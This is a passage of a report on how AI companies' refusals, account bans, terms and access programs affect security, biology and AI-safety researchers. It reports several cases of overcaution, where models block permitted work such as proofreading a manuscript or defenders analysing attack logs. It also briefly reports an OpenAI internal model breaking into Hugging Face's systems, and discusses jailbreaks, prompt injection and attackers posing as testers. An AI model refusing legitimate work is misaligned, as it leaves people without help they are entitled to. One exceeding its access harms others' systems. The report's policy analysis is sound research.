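The case of the security researcher log4j is much better documented. The researcher used OpenAI's models to reverse engineer a 2025 Samsung television and published the work on October 21, 2026. OpenAI banned log4j two days later. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reported the work's central claim, that the televisions record sound and take screenshots for advertising.

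OpenAI's ban cost the researcher log4j about $500 in account credit, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher denied ever using OpenAI's services to look for malicious flaws or build tools to exploit them. On October 26, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that blocks on reverse engineering were mostly accidental, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI restored the account eight days later and apologized in an email, admitting it had "incorrectly deactivated" the researcher's access.

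By then the press had covered the ban, which may have contributed to its reversal, although one case isn't enough to establish that. A doctoral student without a following can't count on press coverage.

OpenAI's email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. 新智元 presents roon's remarks as OpenAI's official permission for all non-malicious reverse engineering, but one employee's remarks on social media do not bind the reviewers who handle later cases.

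### Refusals in security work

A refusal can stop work that depends on the answer as completely as a ban can. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators first tried Claude Opus and Fable. According to 新智元, the safeguards classified the analysis of attack code and logs as an attack and blocked much of it.

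The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own machines and used it to help decode the attacker's encrypted code and reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Hugging Face chose GLM after American models refused its requests. The case is strong evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, since a well-known company was investigating an attack on itself, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm because the investigators got their answer from another model.

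Reporters asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their safeguards were hindering security work. OpenAI pointed to a blog post announcing that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Admission may help Hugging Face with the next attack, but it does not help smaller victims that are unknown to providers.

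Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough for Fable to classify the request as security work and switch the user to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. He thought keywords triggered the switch. Anthropic's classifiers are largely language models, so they probably don't match against a literal list of words, but a language model can also give too much weight to particular words.

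Antipov (2026) reported in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that commercial models can refuse to analyze how an attacker might exploit a software flaw even when the product's owner has authorized the research. The models cannot confirm the permission, and a criminal can easily claim to have it.

OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a brief on a TechCrunch report of July 2026, mentions complaints from both defensive and offensive security professionals. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns companies that rely on hosted models for daily security work to expect refusals, and advises them to track how often these happen. If many companies published such records, outsiders would have refusal rates for real defensive work instead of mostly anecdotes.

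Some refusals are mistakes, and others are deliberate policy. OpenAI said its programming tool, Codex, had blocked reverse engineering by accident, Puri (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. 新智元 reports that Anthropic has confirmed a safeguard that stops people from using Claude Code to clone games. Better classifiers can reduce mistaken refusals, but they would enforce deliberate restrictions more strictly, so a researcher whose work is restricted by policy has to persuade the company to change the policy.

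### Refusals in biology

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's attempt to design a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa. Nigeria's government had called for researchers to develop vaccines after a recent resurgence of the disease. The researcher wanted to use reverse vaccinology, in which a computer searches a virus's genes for epitopes, the small parts of the virus that an immune system might recognize. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and restricted their help, but DeepSeek helped the researcher complete the design.

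The researcher asks what the safeguards achieved if another model answered the same questions. The post does not reproduce the prompts, so readers can't judge whether the withheld parts would have helped someone trying to make Lassa more dangerous. The researcher completed a design, but DeepSeek's help with it may have been poor. The researcher plans to display the epitopes on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and evaluate them as a vaccine. If the design is poor, the laboratory will have spent time and materials that a better model might have saved.

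An American doctoral student in immunology wanted ChatGPT only to arrange and proofread a manuscript the student had already written. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the student complains that ChatGPT blocked even a spelling check. Registering with OpenAI did not help, apparently because the student counted as an individual researcher. The student's department paid for the account, but it was a personal one.

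If the student's description is accurate, this block is hard to justify. A spelling check gives the author no new biological knowledge, whatever the manuscript contains. A request to improve the scientific argument could be different. The student also asked for help to "arrange and furnish" the text, which a classifier might treat as a request for more than spelling. The student could have proofread the paper by hand in a day or two, so the block delayed the work but did not prevent it.

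Both biologists kept their accounts. Anthropic has also banned working scientists (see the chapter on threat reports), but none appears to have said publicly how the ban affected their work.

### Lost records and spoiled experiments

Lost money and data are the best-documented harms of a suspension. Southen and log4j give figures for the lost money. The doctoral candidate lost access to prepaid credits and more than two years of conversations, some about research and some about private matters such as health. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* gathered other users' unverified complaints from November 7, 2026, including reports of lost chats and stored memories.

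A researcher who sends test prompts through the API and saves each answer to a laptop still has the results after a ban, while one who works in the chat app keeps only the conversations they exported beforehand. Prepaid credit is harder to protect, though researchers can limit the loss by buying less at a time.

The claim that bans damage experiments is plausible but rests mostly on inference. The candidate regrets losing the conversations but does not describe a particular experiment that the ban cut short, and log4j had already published the television research. Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous testing requires continued access to a model that stays the same. If the provider updates or retires the model while a researcher waits for an appeal, the researcher may never be able to finish or repeat the measurement.

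A ban partway through an experiment can also bias its results. Suppose a tester plans to send a model 500 plainly harmful requests and then the same 500 disguised by jailbreaks. The model would answer 2% of the plain requests and 12% of the disguised ones, an average of 7%. If the provider bans the tester after 600 requests, the model will have answered only 3.7% of them, about half the true average. Sending the requests in random order avoids this bias, but the smaller sample would still make the estimate less precise.

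Milder sanctions may distort results without the tester noticing. Anthropic can apply stricter filters to an account that repeatedly breaks its rules, as thorough testing requires. Toward the end of such a study, the model may refuse requests from the tester that it would answer from an ordinary user. The tester would then report that the product is safer than it is for most people, including an attacker with a new account.

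Fable's fallback to a weaker model also complicates testing, because those answers are a fair sample of what the product gives its users but not of what Fable itself would write. Testers have to record which model produced each answer, or they will attribute the weaker model's mistakes to Fable. Even an ordinary refusal can have several causes, each of which would need a different repair. Longpre and colleagues explain that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the app cut off the reply.

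### Research that never starts

Experiments that researchers decide not to run aren't logged, so the main evidence about these decisions comes from informal discussions among Longpre, Kapoor, their co-authors and colleagues who test models. Many of these researchers waited until someone else had tried a kind of test, then kept to what that person had done. They also avoided some topics that looked risky. A researcher might study harmful text but not images, for instance, or choose a mild attack over a dangerous one. Some were uncertain about publication and shared findings only with close contacts, so other laboratories couldn't check or build on them.

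Longpre and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how many of them gave up a project. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed, because it includes only people who chose to do safety research. It therefore probably misses the most serious cases of deterrence. But the participants were also arguing for a promise of protection from suspension, so they may have dwelt on bad experiences in the discussions.

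The effect of suspensions is also hard to isolate, because the same researchers worried about lawsuits, received no reply to applications for special access, and disagreed about what responsible testing looks like. Someone who abandons a study of bomb-making instructions may fear a ban, prosecution, a university ethics board or hostile press coverage. As the earlier calculation showed, people who publish under their own names have more to lose from a ban, so some deterrence is likely, but the calculation doesn't measure how much.

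The timing of the known bans could add to the fear. Midjourney banned Southen within hours of the results being published, and OpenAI banned log4j two days after the television research appeared. Researchers may conclude that publishing a finding leads to a ban. A more innocent explanation is that people use a model most heavily just before they publish, and monitoring software may take a few days to add up the suspicious requests. Both explanations fit the two cases, but a cautious researcher may delay publication anyway.

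A published flaw can also do a company serious harm. According to OODA Loop, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, partly because of a report that users could get around their safeguards. Researchers could reasonably worry about how a provider will treat the next person to publish such a report, though this is not evidence that Anthropic punishes people for finding flaws.

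Researchers' fear of suspension may well have grown since 2024, because Anthropic now bans about ten times as many accounts every six months and can ban on suspicion alone. It may instead have eased as appeals became more common. The 2024 discussions can't show which happened, because they describe earlier rules and a much smaller industry.

### Moving to open-weight models

Researchers can avoid suspension by testing a model on their own computers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed that most independent testing was done on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. One reason they gave for Llama's popularity was that researchers who test it have no account to lose.

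Many researchers would choose open models even if nobody were ever suspended. They often need to see a model's internal calculations, compare it with the version that existed before safety training, or keep it unchanged for months, and providers of closed models rarely allow this. For Hugging Face, running GLM-5.2 locally also kept attack data and passwords inside the company, but it had tried Claude first, so that advantage alone did not determine its choice.

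Researchers kept testing OpenAI's models despite the risk of a ban. Longpre and colleagues explain that the models attracted testers because they were powerful, widely used and available through an API. Researchers prefer to test products with millions of users, where a flaw can do immediate harm.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes a new wave of cybersecurity researchers leaving restrictive American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. Together with the cases of Hugging Face and the Lassa researcher, this is good evidence that blocked requests push some people toward other models, but much weaker evidence that the leading AI products now get less safety testing. Most of these people were using AI to study software or viruses. Those who leave Claude still study the television or the vaccine, possibly with a worse tool, and they were not necessarily testing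 Claude when they were customers.

A security researcher who uses Claude every day will sometimes discover by accident that it leaks private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, but one who has switched to GLM won't. The loss is clearer when people who set out to test AI move to open models. Some attacks found on one model also work on others, so their results can still help the providers of closed models. But a downloaded copy of Llama doesn't have ChatGPT's filters, account monitoring or appeals process, and nobody can test those without a ChatGPT account.

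The conclusion that deployed products are less well tested as a result is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, which carry the greatest risk of suspension, but less so for tests of bias or factual errors, because these rarely require a prompt that looks like abuse.

### Telling testers from attackers

Testers and attackers often send the same prompts. A tester might use a published test set that the provider could recognize, but attackers could then copy the test set to pass as testers.

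Attackers already pose as researchers, so a provider can't simply believe everyone who claims to be one. Anthropic reported that the state-backed group that used Claude Code to break into organizations in 2025 had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. In biology, Anthropic says that sophisticated users exploit the overlap between medicine and weapons to maintain "plausible deniability", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

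Kapoor accepts part of this argument. He told VentureBeat that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but should not apply the same terms to malicious users and people doing safety-critical research. In the television case, the provider could have told the difference because log4j had described the project publicly two days before the ban. A reviewer who found that description would still have needed to confirm that the account belonged to log4j, but could probably have done so in a short email exchange.

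Refusals and bans also affect these groups differently. Someone testing safeguards can record a refusal as a result and continue, but a ban ends the test. A vaccine designer or security analyst needs the answer itself, so a refusal causes most of the harm that a ban would. A provider could therefore avoid disrupting many testers' work by relying on refusals and keeping accounts open while a person reviews the case. This would do little for the Lassa researcher, who needs some way to get the withheld answer.

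An attacker whose account stays open can keep probing the safeguards until something works. If a successful answer could help to build a biological weapon, even a few extra days of access may be too dangerous. The case for suspending an account quickly is far weaker when the user is trying to find out what data their television records.

### Who speaks up

People post about suspensions that upset them, while those who have had no trouble with a provider have nothing to report, so readers of OpenAI's forum will overestimate the risk. But some suspended researchers also keep quiet. They may hope to win an appeal, want to stay on good terms with the company, or worry that colleagues will assume they did something wrong. Longpre and colleagues agreed to withhold the names of several of them.

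The number of complaints is therefore a very poor guide to the number of suspensions. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people test models and ten of them complain publicly about a suspension in a year. The public record is compatible with one suspended researcher in ten complaining, which would mean 100 suspensions and a yearly risk of 0.5%. It is also compatible with only one in 500 complaining, which would mean 5,000 suspensions and a risk of 25%.

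The individual accounts also differ in how fully they can be checked. Southen gave a name, a price and a sequence of events, and published the images that led to the first ban. In log4j's case, the provider admitted the error in an email, which the public has seen only as a screenshot the researcher posted. Hugging Face is an established company describing its own investigation. These cases show that enforcement has affected people doing legitimate work.

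The anonymous forum posts deserve less weight because a fraudster could claim to be a doctoral student to get an account back, and even an honest poster may not know which prompt caused the ban. The doctoral candidate and the recruiter both included case numbers, which OpenAI could use to look up what happened. Outsiders can't check those records, and OpenAI has reason not to discuss a customer's account in public.

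## Rules and access programs meant to protect researchers

Researchers who want to test a model without losing their account can check whether the provider's terms allow it or apply to an official program. Neither option helps much if they want to test whether a deployed model will answer dangerous questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid such tests without their agreement, and most of their access programs are for people who use AI to study something else, usually software.

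### What the terms allow

OpenAI's current usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026. It prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as terrorism, weapons development and real-money gambling. Both rules were already in its policy in October 2025. The policy does not define "unsolicited", but the natural reading is any test that OpenAI did not ask for, which would cover nearly all independent research on its safeguards.

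Further down, OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". This is part of the rules against using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, and probably just clarifies that running a benchmark does not count as copying, though a researcher might take it as permission. An arithmetic benchmark is surely fine, but a benchmark of how often the model refuses questions about nerve agents fits both the permission and the prohibition.

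Anthropic forbids users to bypass Claude's guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". This is clearer than OpenAI's rule because researchers can see what would make a test legitimate, though Anthropic does not explain in the policy how to get authorization. Anthropic also says it does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. This exception seems to cover a researcher's own devices, but not Claude, which belongs to Anthropic, without Anthropic's permission.

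The table compares these terms with those of five other companies, as Longpre and colleagues and a related post recorded them in March 2024. Some of the older terms have probably changed.

| Company | Date of terms | Attempts to bypass safeguards | Exceptions for research | Explanation of enforcement | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Prohibited | Case by case, for specific partners | Not guaranteed | Yes |
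| Anthropic | November 2026 | Prohibited | With prior authorization | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Google | March 2024 | Prohibited | Bug bounty for security flaws | Some | None found |
| Meta | March 2024 | Prohibited | Security research, at Meta's sole discretion | None | None found |
| Cohere | March 2024 | Allowed as stress testing | Researchers must disclose flaws appropriately | None | None found |
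| Inflection | March 2024 | Prohibited | None found | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | March 2024 | Prohibited | None found | None | Yes |

Cohere was the most permissive, although it made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute post. Open-weight models also come with terms. Meta's Llama 2 license ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

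Researchers can also reach many models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that run the models, but the providers' rules still apply. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who use Claude through cloud companies and authorized resellers. Any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models must now get OpenAI's approval first. An intermediary that needs this approval has a good reason to cut off a customer who sends hundreds of dangerous prompts, perhaps sooner than OpenAI would, so the researcher has to satisfy both companies.

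OpenAI's ban on training competing models also applies when someone later trains one on outputs from an evaluation. A researcher who posts 10,000 of a model's answers online cannot control who trains on them, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would hold the researcher responsible. A cautious researcher might therefore publish the scores but keep most of the answers private, which makes the work harder for others to check.

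### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules of conduct. Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies offer one safe harbor against lawsuits and another against account suspensions, and they published an open letter in support.

The proposed legal safe harbor, the promise about lawsuits, concerns two American laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted works. A company that adopted the proposal would treat good-faith research as authorized, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any of its own terms that prohibit the research. If anyone else sued the researcher,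 the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

Researchers' fear of legal claims from AI companies is reasonable. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A company can waive only its own claims. It cannot protect a researcher from prosecution, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

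In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A company that never sues anyone can still close an account, so Longpre and colleagues added a technical safe harbor. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even when the research might hurt its interests. They suggest two ways to do this:

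- **Approval in advance.** The company lets trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each partner has its own API keys and is responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.
- **Review after a suspension.** The company goes on suspending accounts as usual but offers an appeal with published criteria, ideally with independent reviewers. It must reinstate anyone whose research turns out to have been in good faith.

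Advance approval protects an experiment from interruption better than an appeal does. But it excludes researchers no partner will vouch for, and a university that has to answer for misuse will probably avoid the riskiest tests. Anyone can appeal, but the researcher has no access while waiting for the result. OpenAI restored log4j's account after 11 days and apologized, which is roughly the result an appeal process is meant to produce.

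### Whether attackers would claim protection

Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on what people did, judged afterward, so criminals could not qualify just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who used a dangerous answer to hurt people, or found a flaw and never reported it, would not qualify, and the company could still sue or ban that person.

Judging testers by their conduct works well in lawsuits, because a court has months to examine what they did. It works less well for suspensions, because a provider may have to decide within hours, before an honest tester has had time to report anything. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling testers from attackers, and they think some exemptions may need review in advance.

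This could be easier if researchers registered tests in advance, giving their names, the dates and a description of the prompts. They would get the same refusals as everyone else, but a reviewer who saw a flag on the account would also see the registration. Registering would require attackers to identify themselves and draw attention to their prompts, so most would do better with a few cheap accounts. Providers could still require approval before tests involving biological weapons.

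Longpre and colleagues say that, under the legal promise, the company must not be the only judge of good faith. This condition matters in practice because a researcher who publishes something that embarrasses the company would otherwise depend on its goodwill.

### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. If that promise still stands, it is in tension with the ban on unsolicited safety testing. In its disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and refers them to its bug bounty for the detailed rules.

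Progress elsewhere was slow. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to American policymakers, noting that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. Eight months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

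HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that reward people for reporting flaws in its customers' systems, published a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists among its foundations the work of Klyman and colleagues and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose AI flaws. The promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as unintended outputs and other odd behavior. Customers must opt in, whereas HackerOne's older promise for ordinary security research applies to new programs by default.

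HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should turn to accepted best practice, and the company may not withdraw the safe harbor retroactively. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt the safe harbor also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, for their own systems only. Such an exemption could remove the grounds for a ban, but it does not commit the company to keeping the account open.

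Anthropic uses HackerOne, and its record there is mixed. In May 2026, the listing for a disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) had since closed showed the older promise for security research, but the field for AI research was blank. A blank field in a closed program is weak evidence of what the company would do. The bug bounty that replaced it is stronger evidence. In its terms, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues had already criticized in 2024. OpenAI's safety bounty runs on a competing platform, Bugcrowd, so HackerOne's defaults do not apply to it.

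*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, argues that companies can protect researchers without waiting for legislation. It recommends that they publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws, with protection from suspensions as well as lawsuits. Such promises would take little effort to write and would give a suspended researcher something to cite in an appeal, which current policies do not.

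Two American legal protections for security researchers may not cover all AI research, and neither stops a company from closing an account. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not count as looking for a security flaw. Security researchers have also won an exemption from section 1201, but in January 2026 HackerOne was still recommending one for AI research.

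### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and inviting them to look gives them a kind of permission. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security holes. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes over someone else's AI agent and makes it leak data or do harm. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

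OpenAI's bounty program also pays outsiders to find ways of evading account restrictions, suspensions and bans. Almost no independent evidence exists on how banned users can return. Participants have reason to read the program's rules closely, because the same behavior outside the program could get them banned.

OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope. It occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply when one opens. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on cataloguing software vulnerabilities.

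Anthropic's public bounty similarly covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email and asks for enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Experienced testers could also apply for an invitation to a separate program for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes that program, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

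The companies have a reasonable argument for these exclusions. A security hole usually has a specific fix, while a jailbreak may be one of thousands of phrasings that work until the next update, and OpenAI prefers reports with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Under these exclusions, however, a researcher who happens to find a jailbreak in Claude can report it but has no general permission to look for one.

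The disclosure rules also suit security holes better than safety research. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability may exist. One successful attack is enough to prove that a security hole exists, but measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers takes hundreds of attempts. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI requires people who report a security incident to share the information unconditionally, which seems to rule out asking for a fix or a publication date in exchange.

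### Trusted access for security and biology

Trusted access programs are meant to spare vetted users refusals like those Hugging Face received. The two largest security programs for Claude and ChatGPT users have several levels.

| Program and level | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | 2 days | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
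| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | 2 weeks, currently longer | Authorized attacks on computer systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | None | Authorized attacks on power grids and other critical systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | None given | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | None given | Advanced authorized security assessments |

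Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to independent researchers on a paid plan, at the Defense level. They must pass Anthropic's usual identity check, describe their work, and let Anthropic store their data unless they have an exemption. They also need to use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys. Large companies will meet these requirements easily, but they may be a nuisance for someone running an experiment from a script on a laptop.

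Two days is fast, and shorter than the seven business days Anthropic promised in a version of its *Cyber Verification Program* from earlier in October. In that version, Anthropic also said it may refuse an organization because it cannot verify what the organization does or because it fears that a government could compel the organization to hand over access. Both reasons could exclude honest applicants in some countries. In an older version, Anthropic admitted that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days.

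OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for the Blue level. According to OpenAI, Blue on its own reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model. Anthropic is more generous here because its Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2. Even after approval, the reduced refusals are off until the user or an administrator turns them on, which may explain some complaints about continued blocking.

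Neither program imposes a general restriction on publication. Anthropic explicitly allows independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure but requires separate approval for work for paying clients. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

Approval does not prevent a ban under either program. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. OpenAI requires approved users to agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy, and "Cyber Abuse" was the reason it gave log4j and the doctoral candidate for closing their accounts. Approval may still make a wrongful ban less likely, because it gives reviewers information about the person that the prompts don't contain. Neither company appears to publish how often it suspends approved users.

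These programs also don't authorize attacks on the model itself. A member of Anthropic's program with the right level of access can use Claude to break into a test server with the owner's permission, but may not jailbreak Claude to see what it would tell a terrorist. The program relaxes safeguards only for security topics and leaves those for biology unchanged.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology, with its own eligibility criteria. It could help someone like the vaccine researcher who turned to DeepSeek. OpenAI's equivalent program did not help the immunology student described in the previous section.

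### Evaluators the companies choose

Some outsiders test the models with the companies' full cooperation. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the nonprofit METR among the organizations that have evaluated its models. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced embedded evaluators, who work for outside organizations but test inside the company and have little reason to fear an automated ban.

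OpenAI also selects applicants for a network of outside red-teamers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. The arrangement is closer to contract work than to independent research because OpenAI chooses the questions.

Longpre and colleagues worry about who gets into access programs. Researchers told them that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help, though this was only an impression, and both companies have added programs since. But any company that picks its own evaluators will tend to favor people it already trusts, and a small group will not think of everything that thousands of outsiders would try.

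Research credits pay for prompts but don't change the rules about which ones a researcher may send. OpenAI has subsidized some researchers' use of its models, and several AI companies have donated credits through the National AI Research Resource, an American program that shares computing resources with academics.

### A student with no affiliation

The table shows how the two companies' rules would apply to a doctoral student who belongs to none of these programs and wants to test how well a deployed model refuses dangerous requests. As in the previous section's example, the student plans to send 500 plainly harmful requests and then the same 500 disguised with jailbreaks.

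| Step | With OpenAI | With Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission | No risk, but OpenAI grants exceptions to "specific partners" | No risk, and authorization would make the jailbreaks legitimate |
| Sends the plain requests without permission | **At risk:** unsolicited safety testing | **At risk:** Anthropic can act on suspicion, though a blocked request alone is not a violation |
| Sends the jailbreaks without permission | **At risk:** circumventing safeguards | **At risk:** bypassing guardrails |
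| Continues after a warning | **At risk:** repeated violations | **At risk:** further grounds for suspicion |
| Switches to a colleague's account after a ban | **At risk:** a new account that continues the same forbidden test | **At risk:** ban evasion, and the colleague also breaks the rules |
| Publishes all the answers | **Possibly at risk:** others may train competing models on them | Little risk unless the student trains a model on them |

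Asking for permission first is clearly the best start. The student would have to persuade OpenAI to treat one person without a track record as a partner. OpenAI considers the applicant, the proposed use, the safeguards and the applicant's commitment to follow the rules, and may require written terms. Daybreak Blue would not help, because it covers security work on other systems. The student could ask Anthropic for authorization through its address for jailbreak reports, but Anthropic set up that address for people who have already found something. If Anthropic doesn't reply, the student will have told the company about the plan without getting permission.

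A student who goes ahead anyway will probably get a warning before losing an OpenAI account, but Anthropic does not have to give one before closing an account. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the common causes of warnings. A student who is warned can stop, which spoils the measurement, or continue, which makes the next violation look deliberate. OpenAI may deactivate accounts whose owners keep breaking the rules after a warning.

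An appeal would be difficult to win. OpenAI invites appeals from users who think it has made a mistake in enforcing its policy. The student's best argument is that the research was harmless and useful, but OpenAI made no mistake under the policy as written, because the student tested the safeguards without an invitation. The same is true at Anthropic, where the student bypassed the guardrails without authorization. A sympathetic reviewer could still reinstate the account, but neither policy requires this, a gap that a technical safe harbor would fill.

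The student could reduce the risk by sending fewer prompts, but the result would be much less precise. Suppose, as before, that the model answers 2% of the plain requests and 12% of the disguised ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points with 500 requests of each kind and about 10 points with 50, so the smaller study could barely show that the jailbreaks worked at all.
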